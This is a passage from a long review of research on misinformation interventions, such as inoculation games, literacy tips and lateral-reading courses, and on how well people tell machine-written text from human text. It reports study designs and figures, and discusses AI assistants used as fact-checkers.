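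That concern is reasonable, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had also worked with experiments from the same group. The two reanalyses are closer on discrimination than their conclusions suggest. Gains of a point or two that looked like no effect in single experiments could well be clear in a pool of 37,025 people. The reanalyses do conflict on bias, since the earlier one found a shift towards judging items "false" in almost every group of players. The newer one covers many more experiments and includes videos as well as games, which may account for some of the difference, but Simchon and colleagues report no added bias for the games either.

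The choice of items matters more than either point. Signal detection theory measures how well people sort items into two groups, whatever the groups are. In the video trials, the groups were manipulative and neutral posts. Whether people who sort those posts better are also better at recognising falsehood depends on how often the manipulative posts are false and the neutral ones true.

Suppose 20 of 100 true stories and 60 of 100 false ones try to provoke outrage. A reader who spots every such attempt and rejects those stories accepts 80 true stories and 40 false ones, a respectable d′ of about 1.1 for telling true from false. If only 20 of the false stories tried to provoke outrage, as with the true ones, the reader would accept 80 of each and d′ would be zero. In both cases, the reader would get a perfect score on a test of spotting outrage.

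Pennycook and colleagues' result looks much like the second case, and Simchon and colleagues' result doesn't contradict it, because people can get better at sorting manipulative from neutral content without getting better at sorting true from false. Spotting manipulation has some value of its own, since accurate stories can mislead too. But organisations usually promote these games and videos as protection against fake news, and that claim depends on people getting better at telling true from false.

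### Other attempts to add up the evidence

In the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, inoculation seemed to work as intended. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible (*d* = −0.36) and real information more credible (*d* = 0.20). The twelve studies that measured discernment showed a gain of 0.20. A general rise in suspicion would have lowered belief in real information, so on the face of it these results count against the criticism that inoculation just makes people more suspicious.

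The meta-analysis's figures for misinformation and real information aren't reliable enough to show whether inoculation sharpens judgement or makes people more suspicious. In their letter *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) report that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the misinformation figure should not have been included. Eight measured something other than credibility, and three reported only composite scores. At least 11 of the 26 studies behind the figure for real information also measured the wrong thing, and these carried about 41% of the weight.

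Loughnan and colleagues also found implausible sample sizes and data that Lu and colleagues had taken from the wrong experimental groups. They object to how Lu and colleagues sorted interventions into active and passive, which undermines that comparison. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) replied with *Correction*, which clarifies several points in their methods section. The letter matters beyond one journal because the American Psychological Association's consensus statement had cited the meta-analysis.

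*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. Without ratings of true content, it can't show whether people became better at judging content or more suspicious.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* avoids that problem. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares many interventions at once through the control groups their experiments share, and it uses the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments. Media literacy training and inoculation both made people stricter without making them better judges. So did writing letters to older people, which some researchers had tried as a form of prebunking. Accuracy prompts changed neither skill nor strictness.

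Financial incentives were the exception, improving discrimination without changing strictness. Paying people doesn't teach them about news, so these participants presumably had some ability that they weren't otherwise using. Pfänder and Altay similarly suggest that the trouble may lie in motivation and attention, since most people can already tell true from false when an experimenter asks them.

This analysis contradicts Simchon and colleagues about inoculation, but it has much less data on that question. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in its first analysis had received an inoculation, and 2,711 of 30,530 in an extended one. More than 5,000 people in the first analysis had received media literacy training, so the finding about literacy deserves more confidence. In the extended analysis, discrimination did improve after three to four weeks, and people also became stricter. It's hard to see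 why a lesson would start to work only after people had had time to forget it, and the late result may come from a different set of experiments.

A neutral comparison would help, and Pfänder and Altay set out to make one. In December 2024 they registered a plan to collect raw data on every kind of individual intervention and calculate d′ and c the same way for each experiment. By June 2025 they had 13 experiments, on literacy lessons, warning labels and similar measures, but none on inoculation. In slides from that month, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), they concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether interventions help people discriminate or only make them more sceptical. The literature on inoculation is also unclear on this point.

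There may be more direct ways to train judgement. *An inductive learning intervention to improve news veracity discernment* (2026) describes three experiments, with 1,135 people in total, in which participants classified headlines as true or false and immediately learned whether they were right, without being given a list of warning signs. In the first experiment, with 214 people, the training improved discernment, but the statistical evidence was weak. On the usual scale, this means the data were at most three times as likely if the training worked as if it didn't.

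### When true and false stories read alike

This dispute matters more once machines write the text. People succeed in these experiments partly because of the style of false news. Pfänder and Altay note that false stories tend to be more sensational, more surprising and more politically slanted than true ones, among other differences, and that readers probably pick up on some of this. When a language model writes false stories in the same sober style as true ones, readers' impressions of the two move closer together, so d′ falls even though readers are no less careful.

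Suspicion then becomes more expensive. Suppose that readers adjust their cut-off so that they believe only 26% of false stories, as the invented class did after its lesson. How many true stories they still believe depends on their d′:

| Discrimination (d′) | False stories believed | True stories believed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26% | 80% |
| 0.77 | 26% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 37% |
| 0 | 26% | 26% |

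In the last row, readers reject three quarters of falsehoods and three quarters of everything else. A study that measured only responses to falsehoods would give all four rows the same score. The old practice of testing only false items, already a flaw in studies of clumsy fake tweets, would therefore be much more misleading in a study of polished machine-written text.

Machine writing won't completely remove readers' ability to tell true stories from false ones, because they also judge a story by what they already know and by who published it, and a model can't change either by writing well. But it can remove many of the clues readers might get from style, which would make lessons that rely on style less useful.

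Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading content on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A campaign telling people that machines can now write convincing falsehoods would be a similar warning. Unless it also gave people a way to check stories, it could at most move their cut-off for believing them.

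## Literacy tips, school courses and checking the source

Some media literacy lessons teach people to examine a story more closely, while others teach them to check other sources to decide whether to trust it. A well-written falsehood is a much bigger problem for the first kind.

### A list of tips

In April 2017 Facebook put ten "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of people's feeds in 14 countries and printed them in newspaper advertisements. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines, because a shocking claim that sounds unbelievable probably is. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested the list on 4,907 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. A randomly chosen group read the tips, and everyone then rated the accuracy of headlines that had actually been published.

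People rated 32% of false headlines as accurate without the tips and 24% with them, while the figures for mainstream headlines were 57% and 55%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.64 to 0.83 and the criterion (c) from 0.15 to 0.29. The tips therefore seem to have made readers both stricter and somewhat better at judging, although these estimates are rough because they come from rounded group averages. About three weeks later, two thirds of the gain in discernment had disappeared.

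Guess and colleagues used some participants' browsing records to check whether the lost trust in mainstream headlines outweighed the benefit. Americans mostly read well-known outlets, and the tips lowered belief mainly in headlines that people already found implausible. The researchers estimated that people given the tips would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they came across, compared with 62.9% without them. But they found no sign that the tips changed which news sites people visited.

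A study in India tested six tips adapted from Facebook and WhatsApp messages. Among 3,273 Hindi speakers recruited online, most of them graduates, the tips lowered belief in false headlines from 49% to 44% and in mainstream ones from 63% to 60%. By these figures d′, a measure of how well readers tell the two apart, was 0.36 without the tips and 0.40 with them, so the tips made readers a little more suspicious but hardly any better at judging. A second survey a few weeks later found no effect.

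The tips did not work for 3,744 voters in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, whom interviewers visited in person. These voters believed 62% of the false headlines and 72% of the mainstream ones, and the tips changed neither figure reliably. Only 11% of them used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online group, so rules for judging headlines in a feed may have meant little to them.

More recent trials have again found that short lessons can make people too suspicious. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that American adults became more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, trained American social media users to recognise clickbait. Afterwards they engaged with it less and caught more of it, but they were no better overall at telling it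 apart from ordinary headlines.

### An hour at home

If a list of tips is too little, teaching people in person might help. Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, sent trained interviewers to homes in Gaya, in the Indian state of Bihar, during the 2019 general election. In visits of 45 to 60 minutes, they showed people how to search for a photograph's origin and how to use a fact-checking website. They also corrected four viral political stories and left a flyer with six tips. A comparison group learned about plastic pollution instead.

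Two weeks later the interviewers went back and showed 1,224 people twelve false stories and two true ones. On average, the training had made no difference. It had helped people who didn't support the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) recognise false stories that favoured the party, but had made BJP supporters worse at recognising the same stories.

This is weaker evidence against training than it looks. People already recognised 9.9 of the twelve false stories on average, which left little room to improve. Respondents voted between the two visits, when party loyalties were at their strongest. The lesson was largely about looking things up, but the test measured what people believed, and Badrinathan didn't record whether anyone had used the tools.

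### Courses that last for weeks

In 2019 Stanford researchers tried a longer course in the six high schools of one American district. The Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* identifies the district as Lincoln, Nebraska. Over three months, teachers gave six one-hour lessons on lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its author. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students also learned to judge search results quickly and ignore low-quality sites.

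In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) compared 271 students who took lessons in lateral reading with 228 who had the usual government classes. Students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online content. The Digital Inquiry Group, which designed the lessons, reports that students' ability to find good information nearly doubled compared with the control group.

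The largest trial, reported in *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025), also took place in Bihar. The researchers worked with a state government agency to enrol 13,592 students, mostly aged 13 to 18, in 583 villages. About half the villages received four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between, and the others received classes in conversational English. The lessons covered health misinformation, common biases and ways to check a source. In the last class, students practised disagreeing with a parent who had shared something false at dinner.

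A few weeks after the course, students in the treated villages were better at telling true health claims from false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. That moves a typical student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. The course had not covered six of the eight claims. Four months later, in a follow-up with 2,059 students, the gain was 0.26. Students were also better at judging viral political stories (0.31), although the course had avoided politics. Their parents also got better at judging health claims (0.27), perhaps because the students had brought home handouts and homework.

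Some of the gain may come from students becoming more skeptical in general, rather than better at telling true claims from false ones. The true health claims included that smoking causes lung cancer and that handwashing prevents infections. Nearly everyone already believed these, so more skeptical students would mostly have doubted the false claims. The political stories are better evidence of improved judgment, since belief in the false ones fell while belief in the true ones hardly changed.

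The two sets of villages also had different teachers, so some of the effect may come from the teachers and not the lessons. Journalists and fact-checkers helped teach the misinformation course, while a local consultant recruited the English teachers. The misinformation course had no overall effect on whether students chose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine or volunteered to dispel rumours in their community.

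| Intervention | Time | People | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, United States (Guess and colleagues) | Minutes | 4,907 | Better; about a third of the gain left after three weeks |
| Tips, India, online (Guess and colleagues) | Minutes | 3,273 | Slightly better; nothing measurable weeks later |
| Tips, India, in person (Guess and colleagues) | Minutes | 3,744 | None |
| Home visit, Gaya (Badrinathan) | Up to an hour | 1,224 | None on average after two weeks |
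| Lateral reading lessons, Lincoln (Wineburg and colleagues) | Six hours over three months | 499 | Better at judging credibility |
| Classes, Bihar (Amar and colleagues) | Six hours over 14 weeks | 13,592 | Better; most of the gain left after four months |

Longer teaching probably works better, as the table suggests, but the longer courses also differed in other ways. They taught teenagers in classrooms, while the shorter interventions went to adults, and the one in Gaya took place during an election. Amar and colleagues found that students needed at least two sessions to show any effect, but warn that the students who kept coming may have differed from those who stopped.

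The network meta-analysis that found literacy training made people stricter without making them better judges is discouraging, but it doesn't settle the matter. Amar and colleagues list six earlier experiments on media literacy, and the longest intervention took an hour, so researchers know much more about short lessons than about courses. The American Psychological Association's statement by van der Linden and colleagues describes a similar shortage of research in health literacy, where a review of community programmes found seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles.

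### How lateral reading works

The Lincoln lessons came from watching professionals. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, gave live websites to ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates and asked them to think aloud. One site, minimumwage.com, carried an article arguing that raising American wages to Danish levels would make food dearer and jobs scarcer. It looked professional and linked to the *New York Times*. One fact-checker worked like this:

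1. She looked at the article for six seconds, clicked on "About" and learned that a body called the Employment Policies Institute ran the site.
2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab. It described itself as a non-profit research organisation, which she called "profoundly not helpful".
3. She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying. It described the institute as a front group created by a public relations firm.
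4. She followed the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the page for the institute's name. The story quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office.

One fact-checker traced the site to Berman and Company, a firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, in a little over two minutes, after barely reading the article. All ten fact-checkers made the connection. Six of the historians and 40% of the students also did, but both groups took much longer.

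Most of the historians and students read vertically, staying on the page and examining it closely. This misled many students in another task. Participants compared an article on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but 60% of the students chose the College. They liked its abstract, its references, the doctor's name, the clear headings and the lack of advertisements.

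Whoever makes a page controls all of those features. A language model can now supply an abstract, tidy headings and a scientific tone in seconds, so close reading is less useful for judging whether a page is reliable. The fact-checker's method is much less affected because she used almost nothing from the article itself. If a model had written the article, with better prose and more convincing figures, she would have taken the same steps and reached the same answer.

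People can also check a claim without the internet. Only 19% of the Bihar students used it, so their course taught them whom to ask, such as a government community health worker about a health claim. It also taught them to notice emotional language, and Amar and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two. If the gains came mainly from noticing emotional language, they may shrink when false messages are calm and well written, but there is less reason to expect that if they came from knowing whom to ask.

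With lateral reading, however, people mostly learn about the source. The fact-checker learned who had paid for the article, but not whether higher wages raise food prices. An industry lobby can be right about that, so a reader who wanted to know would have to look at what economists have found.

### Where checking elsewhere fails

Invented references are the simplest trap. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the reference list on the College's article, and many took it as a sign that they could trust the page. Of the ten references, one was to an online dictionary and two were to Yahoo blogs. A language model can produce a more impressive list, with the names of real journals attached to articles that don't exist. Searching for a title or two will usually expose this, so invented references mainly fool people who don't look beyond the page.

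An invented organisation is harder to expose. When DC Weekly, the Russian operation's imitation of an American news outlet, was new, a search for its name would probably have found little except its own pages. That result should make a reader cautious, but a search for an honest local news site in its first month would look much the same.

Searching also takes skill. One historian did try to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, but she typed the name with a space, as minimum wage.com, and without quotation marks. She got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative" didn't help, so she went back to reading the article.

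Language models make it easier to produce that kind of result on purpose. Suppose someone wants a town to believe that its new water meters cause headaches. In an afternoon, they could use a language model to set up websites for a fake patients' association, a fake retired engineer and a fake local news outlet, all making the claim in different words. A resident who searched for the claim would find three sources that agree and might think they had checked it properly. A fact-checker would ask who runs each site and whether any of them had done its own reporting.

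Established outlets can also be unreliable. Amar and colleagues describe how, during the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, several prominent Indian news outlets broadcast unverified or doctored footage, some of it from video games. Someone who checked a clip against a well-known channel might have seen it confirmed there. The Bihar course avoided recommending particular outlets partly because even established ones can get things wrong. The minimumwage.com check worked because a reporter had gone to look for an office, and lateral reading depends on reporting of that kind.

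The most practical objection to checking sources is the effort it takes. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025), which tested short lessons on spotting AI-made images, describes checking methods such as lateral reading as too slow and demanding for everyday use. Two minutes is little effort for a story that someone is about to act on or pass to friends, but few people will spend that long on each of a hundred posts.

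### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant could remove much of that effort, since it can search, read several pages and answer within seconds. But this only helps if the assistant describes those pages accurately. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested assistants with questions about the news. They found, as quoted by Stafford, that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

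Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, which is the more worrying problem for anyone using an assistant to check a claim. An assistant that credits a statement to the wrong outlet misleads a lateral reader, who needs to know who is behind it.

These figures describe assistants from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The study found some improvement over a BBC test from earlier that year. It also measured how well assistants report the news, which is a different task from judging whether a claim is true. So the figures don't measure the chance that a current assistant will get a fact-check wrong.

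DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to a model's verdict by showing Americans political headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true from false. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. Today's models should make fewer such mistakes, but people who accept a verdict without looking further will still believe the ones that remain.

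Better models also won't fully solve the problem of planted pages. An assistant that searches for the water meters will find the same three sites the resident found, and unless it checks who runs them, it may report that several sources agree. The resident would then see less than by visiting the sites directly, because the answer might not show that two of them appeared last week.

Readers who ask the assistant who runs minimumwage.com, and then open the page it cites, are still reading laterally, and probably faster than the fact-checker's two minutes. If they ask only whether the article is true, they get another fluent text that they have to take on trust.

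## Whether people can tell machine text from human text

Some educators want media literacy to include a lesson on recognising machine-written text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) argues that if people can learn to do this, it should become a core skill for teachers and students. The skill wouldn't show readers which stories are true, but it could help them notice when posts that seem to come from many people are machine-written.

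Published figures for how accurately people tell machine text from human text range from 28% to almost 100%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the spread comes from who was judging and how the researchers set up the test.

### Ordinary readers

The best-known result, from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), predates ChatGPT. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, freelancing and home-rental sites. Real users wrote some of them, and language models trained for the purpose wrote the rest. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time. Accuracy was about the same when they were paid for right answers (51.6%) or told after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

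Their answers weren't random, though. People agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, so they must have been sharing some rules of thumb, and the rules didn't work. The researchers compared features of the texts with what readers guessed and with who had really written them:

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical passages | a machine | machine text |
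| Repetition | a machine | machine text |
| Grammatical mistakes | a machine | human text |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | a machine | human text |
| "I" and "my", or talk of family | a person | neither |
| Greater length, spontaneous wording, a focus on the past | a person | neither |

Only the first two rules helped, and the others cancelled the benefit. In a separate task, 1,300 people marked whether the same kind of text was nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, without having to say who wrote it. Jakesch and colleagues then classified a text as machine-written if at least a third of its raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, so the texts contained clues that readers failed to use when asked directly who wrote them.

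The mistakes readers share are also easy to exploit. The researchers trained software to predict which texts readers would take for human, then used it to select machine-written texts that it predicted would pass as human. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written.

Readers did somewhat better in a more recent test. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them machine-written. After the researchers screened out poor-quality answers, 7,943 judgements remained, and about 59% were correct. People leaned slightly towards answering "human". They tended to call a text machine-written when it struck them as monotonous or incoherent, but the reasons they gave were barely related to whether they were right.

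Loth and colleagues are much more pessimistic. From 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people, they conclude that readers cannot tell machine text from human text at all. Their experiment can't support so strong a claim, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human text. With so few, the researchers would miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation more often than they would detect it, and that is roughly the edge that a reader with 55% accuracy has.

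The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues say that each participant judged at least five items, with a median of twelve, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each. This affects their finding that accuracy improves over the first 15 to 20 items and declines after about 30, because if everyone judged at least one item, no more than 43 people can have reached the thirtieth. The result is compatible with readers being unable to tell the texts apart, and also with their doing slightly better than chance, as Kalashnikova and colleagues found.

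In all these experiments, people knew that a machine might have written the text. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar tested what happens when nobody raises the possibility. They showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-written messages, such as an apology sent by email (Molnar describes the design in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*). One group received no information about the source. According to Dolan (2026), in *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, these people assumed that a human had written the messages, and they thought well of the sender. So 59% is probably too generous for everyday reading.

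### Knowing the subject doesn't help much

One might expect a surgeon to notice a machine's imitation of a surgical paper. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, many of which tested professionals on the kind of text they read at work. The results are poor:

- Lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.
- Trainee teachers judging school essays were right 49.9% of the time.
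- Readers on a medical school's admissions committee were right about 56% of personal statements.
- Experienced oral and facial surgeons, who read whole manuscripts of about 2,500 words, were right 54% of the time.

There are exceptions. Two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two poetry critics both picked out the machine's poem.

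Ramos concludes that people generally don't do reliably better than chance. The review probably makes them look a little worse than they are. Only two of its 24 results for text count as clearly above 50%, but Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. By that method, a panel of 20 readers who were right 70% of the time wouldn't count as better than guessing, and a panel of two never could. Average scores are low, but the review can't show that skilled individuals are rare.

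Personal experience of a subject doesn't seem to help either. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked people to judge advice on diabetes and back pain. Those who had lived with the condition were no better than the others at spotting the machine's advice. A patient forum therefore can't count on its members to notice when a chatbot wrote a post.

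### Knowing the machine does

Familiarity with language models seems to matter far more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, along with a model-written counterpart to each that had the same title and subtitle. The freelancers saw the articles in random order, judged whether a person or a model had written each one, and explained each judgment in a paragraph.

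Four of the readers either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Even so, they rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Another five readers, who regularly used models for writing and editing, caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles in the same set and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

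The non-experts made some of the same mistakes as the readers in the earlier experiments. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and thought that people write more grammatically than models do. The experts knew that people make more mistakes, and knew which words the models of the time overused, such as *testament* and *crucial*. About 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary and 36% mentioned sentence structure, such as a habit of listing things in threes. Others noticed that every person quoted in an article spoke in the same voice. One expert noticed that the models kept choosing the same names for invented people, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained an Emily or a Sarah.

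The experts then judged four more batches, each with 30 human and 30 machine articles. In one batch, GPT-4o had paraphrased its own text. In the last batch, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1-pro a guidebook of the signs the experts said they looked for and told it to avoid them. The table shows the percentage of machine articles each expert caught.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro with the guidebook |
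|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
| 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

By majority vote, the five experts misclassified one article in 300. People usually quote this impressive figure, but it measures the panel's accuracy, not a typical member's. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 99% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, voting raises that to only 59%. Voting also hid Expert 3's collapse in accuracy, because the other four outvoted that expert. On the last batch, the average expert caught 74% of the machine's articles.

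The experts were also unusual readers, and they worked in unusual conditions. Russell and colleagues found one reader who did nearly perfectly, then looked for four more with a similar background. They earned $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, which implies they spent four to eight minutes on each one, much longer than people spend on a post in a feed.

The other optimistic result comes from people with even more expertise. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 specialists who worked in or studied language technology and had experience with machine-written text. Some had already spent a year or two researching how to detect it. Each judged texts in their native language, and their average accuracy was 87.6% across nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages.

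Wang and colleagues chose specialists to find the upper limit of human ability. Their figure is good evidence against the claim that nobody can tell machine text from human text. It provides little evidence about the public's ability, and it isn't very precise even for specialists, because a single person judged most of the datasets.

### What else moves the figures

How well people do depends heavily on the format of the test. In some experiments they see one text and must say whether a person or a machine wrote it. In others they see one of each side by side and pick the human one, which is easier because they can compare the two. For a reader with sensitivity d′ and no bias toward either answer, signal detection theory predicts a proportion correct of Φ(d′/2) on single texts and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs. The second formula also gives the AUC, which measures performance on the same task.

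By this arithmetic, the 59% accuracy that Kalashnikova and colleagues found for texts labelled one at a time would be about 63% in pairs. Wang and colleagues used pairs for most of their datasets, so a reader judging a single post should expect to do worse than that study's average.

Genre and length matter too, as some of their results show:

| Texts | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic tweets in dialect | Single | 50.1% |
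| Arabic news | Pairs | 92.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 50.7% |
| Vietnamese news | Pairs | 80.3% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pairs | 79.7% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single | 80.0% |
| Russian news | Pairs | 100.0% |
| English peer reviews | Pairs | 99.8% |

A specialist reading single tweets did no better than chance. A tweet of two sentences gives a reader little opportunity to notice a repeated habit. Most of the errors were machine tweets mistaken for human ones. In Gulf Arabic, the specialist recognised 81% of the human tweets but only 27% of those by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are hard to tell apart because models have seen so many in training that they imitate them closely. For misinformation, the tweets are the more worrying result, since a false claim often arrives as a short post with no matching human version to compare it with.

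People can misjudge long texts, as the surgeons did with 2,500-word manuscripts, and do well on short ones. Wang and colleagues list an earlier study in which 203 people correctly judged 78% of social media comments but only 57% of news items. The machine text came from GPT-3.5, which was perhaps bad at sounding like someone arguing online. Results for one genre don't reliably predict results for another, especially when the model also changes.

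The evidence doesn't clearly show that machine text is easier to detect in languages for which models have less training text. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, 576 Hungarian readers were right about 66% of stories, which is good for ordinary readers. But 20 university instructors judging translations from English into Arabic were right only 28% of the time. That is much worse than guessing, so they must have noticed some real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Wang and colleagues found that one Italian reader identified GPT-4o's text every time, but did less well (88%) with a much smaller model that its developers had tuned for Italian. A propagandist who wants convincing text in a smaller language may not need the biggest model.

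People's expectations also change their answers. Ramos describes a small study in which women chatted by text with either a person or an AI system. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when the researchers had told them beforehand that it might be an AI, and 52% of the time otherwise. People seem to assume by default that a person is writing. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites an experiment in which evaluators recognised 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of machine ones. At that low point, they were labelling about two thirds of both the human and the machine texts as human, so the 67% reflected a habit of answering "human" rather than skill at recognising human writing.

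Finally, the chance that a flagged article is really machine-written depends on how common machine text is. Most experiments use an even mix of human and machine text, which is rare in real collections. If 100 of 1,000 articles were machine-written, someone as accurate as Russell and colleagues' non-experts would flag 57 of those, along with roughly 470 of the 900 human ones. Only 11% of the flagged articles would be machine-written, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking articles at random. One of the experts would flag about 93 machine articles and wrongly flag 36 human ones, so 72% of the flagged articles would be machine-written.

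*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) discusses Amazon reviews that accuse a book's author of using AI. The reviewer may know the signs of machine text or only think they do, and it is an open question which is more common.

### Learning from feedback

If experts are good at spotting machine text because they are familiar with it, perhaps other people can gain that familiarity quickly. The best evidence for this is a Czech experiment, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of texts from a large collection of Czech writing, including fiction, blogs and speech, and had it continue them. They then showed 254 native speakers 17 pairs of excerpts, each about 100 words long, and asked which excerpt in each pair a person had written. One came from the original text and the other from the machine's continuation.

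Half the participants saw the correct answer after every pair, and they were right 65.1% of the time. The other half learned how they had done only at the end, and they were right 55.4% of the time. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each new pair for the group that got feedback throughout, but didn't rise for the other group. Kalashnikova and colleagues similarly found that practice without training had almost no effect.

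Feedback also corrected participants' tendency to assume that whichever text read better was the human one, even though they found the machine's excerpt easier to read about 70% of the time. Readers elsewhere may be making the same mistake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people identified the author of a poem correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Similarly, Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports that readers of short stories often preferred the AI versions until they learned who had written them. People who judge by the quality of the prose will therefore be wrong more often as the models improve.

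Feedback's effect on confidence may be more valuable than the ten-point gain in accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, at a little over 4 on a scale of 1 to 7. But the most confident answers were usually right in the group with feedback, while in the group without it they were the least accurate, at below 50%. A teacher without this training therefore has little reason to trust a feeling of certainty that a pupil has cheated.

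The gain is modest. An accuracy of 65% in pairs corresponds to about 61% for single texts, close to what Kalashnikova and colleagues' untrained readers managed, although the languages and texts were different. The participants were mostly young and educated, with an average age of 24, and took the test in one sitting. Nobody retested them, so it isn't known whether they kept the skill for even a week.

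Other attempts at training have done worse. Feedback made no difference in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because participants judged single profiles written by models that the researchers had trained for this kind of text. Shulman and colleagues trained some participants to recognise AI-written health advice and found no effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes earlier work in which training raised accuracy with GPT-3's text to only about 55%. Given these results, a short course for the general public would probably achieve little, though the Czech result is more hopeful.

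The Czech experiment also seems to contradict the idea that using AI makes people better judges, because participants who used it often did no better than those who rarely did. But Russell and colleagues' experts used language models for writing, while some of their non-experts used them only for other tasks. Someone who edits a model's drafts every day gets months of practice with text whose source they know, which asking a chatbot for recipes doesn't provide. This explanation fits both results, but there were only five experts, and nobody has shown that the same routine would make an ordinary reader an expert.

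### How quickly the skill goes out of date

Expert 3 caught 93% of the paraphrased articles by GPT-4o but only 17% of those by o1-pro, which OpenAI released while the experiments were under way. This reader had come to treat contractions, slang and words like *just* and *actually* as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely. Expert 2, who relied heavily on a list of words that OpenAI's models overuse and had never used Claude, had a milder version of the same problem, catching only 80% of Claude's articles and flagging 30% of the human articles mixed in with them.

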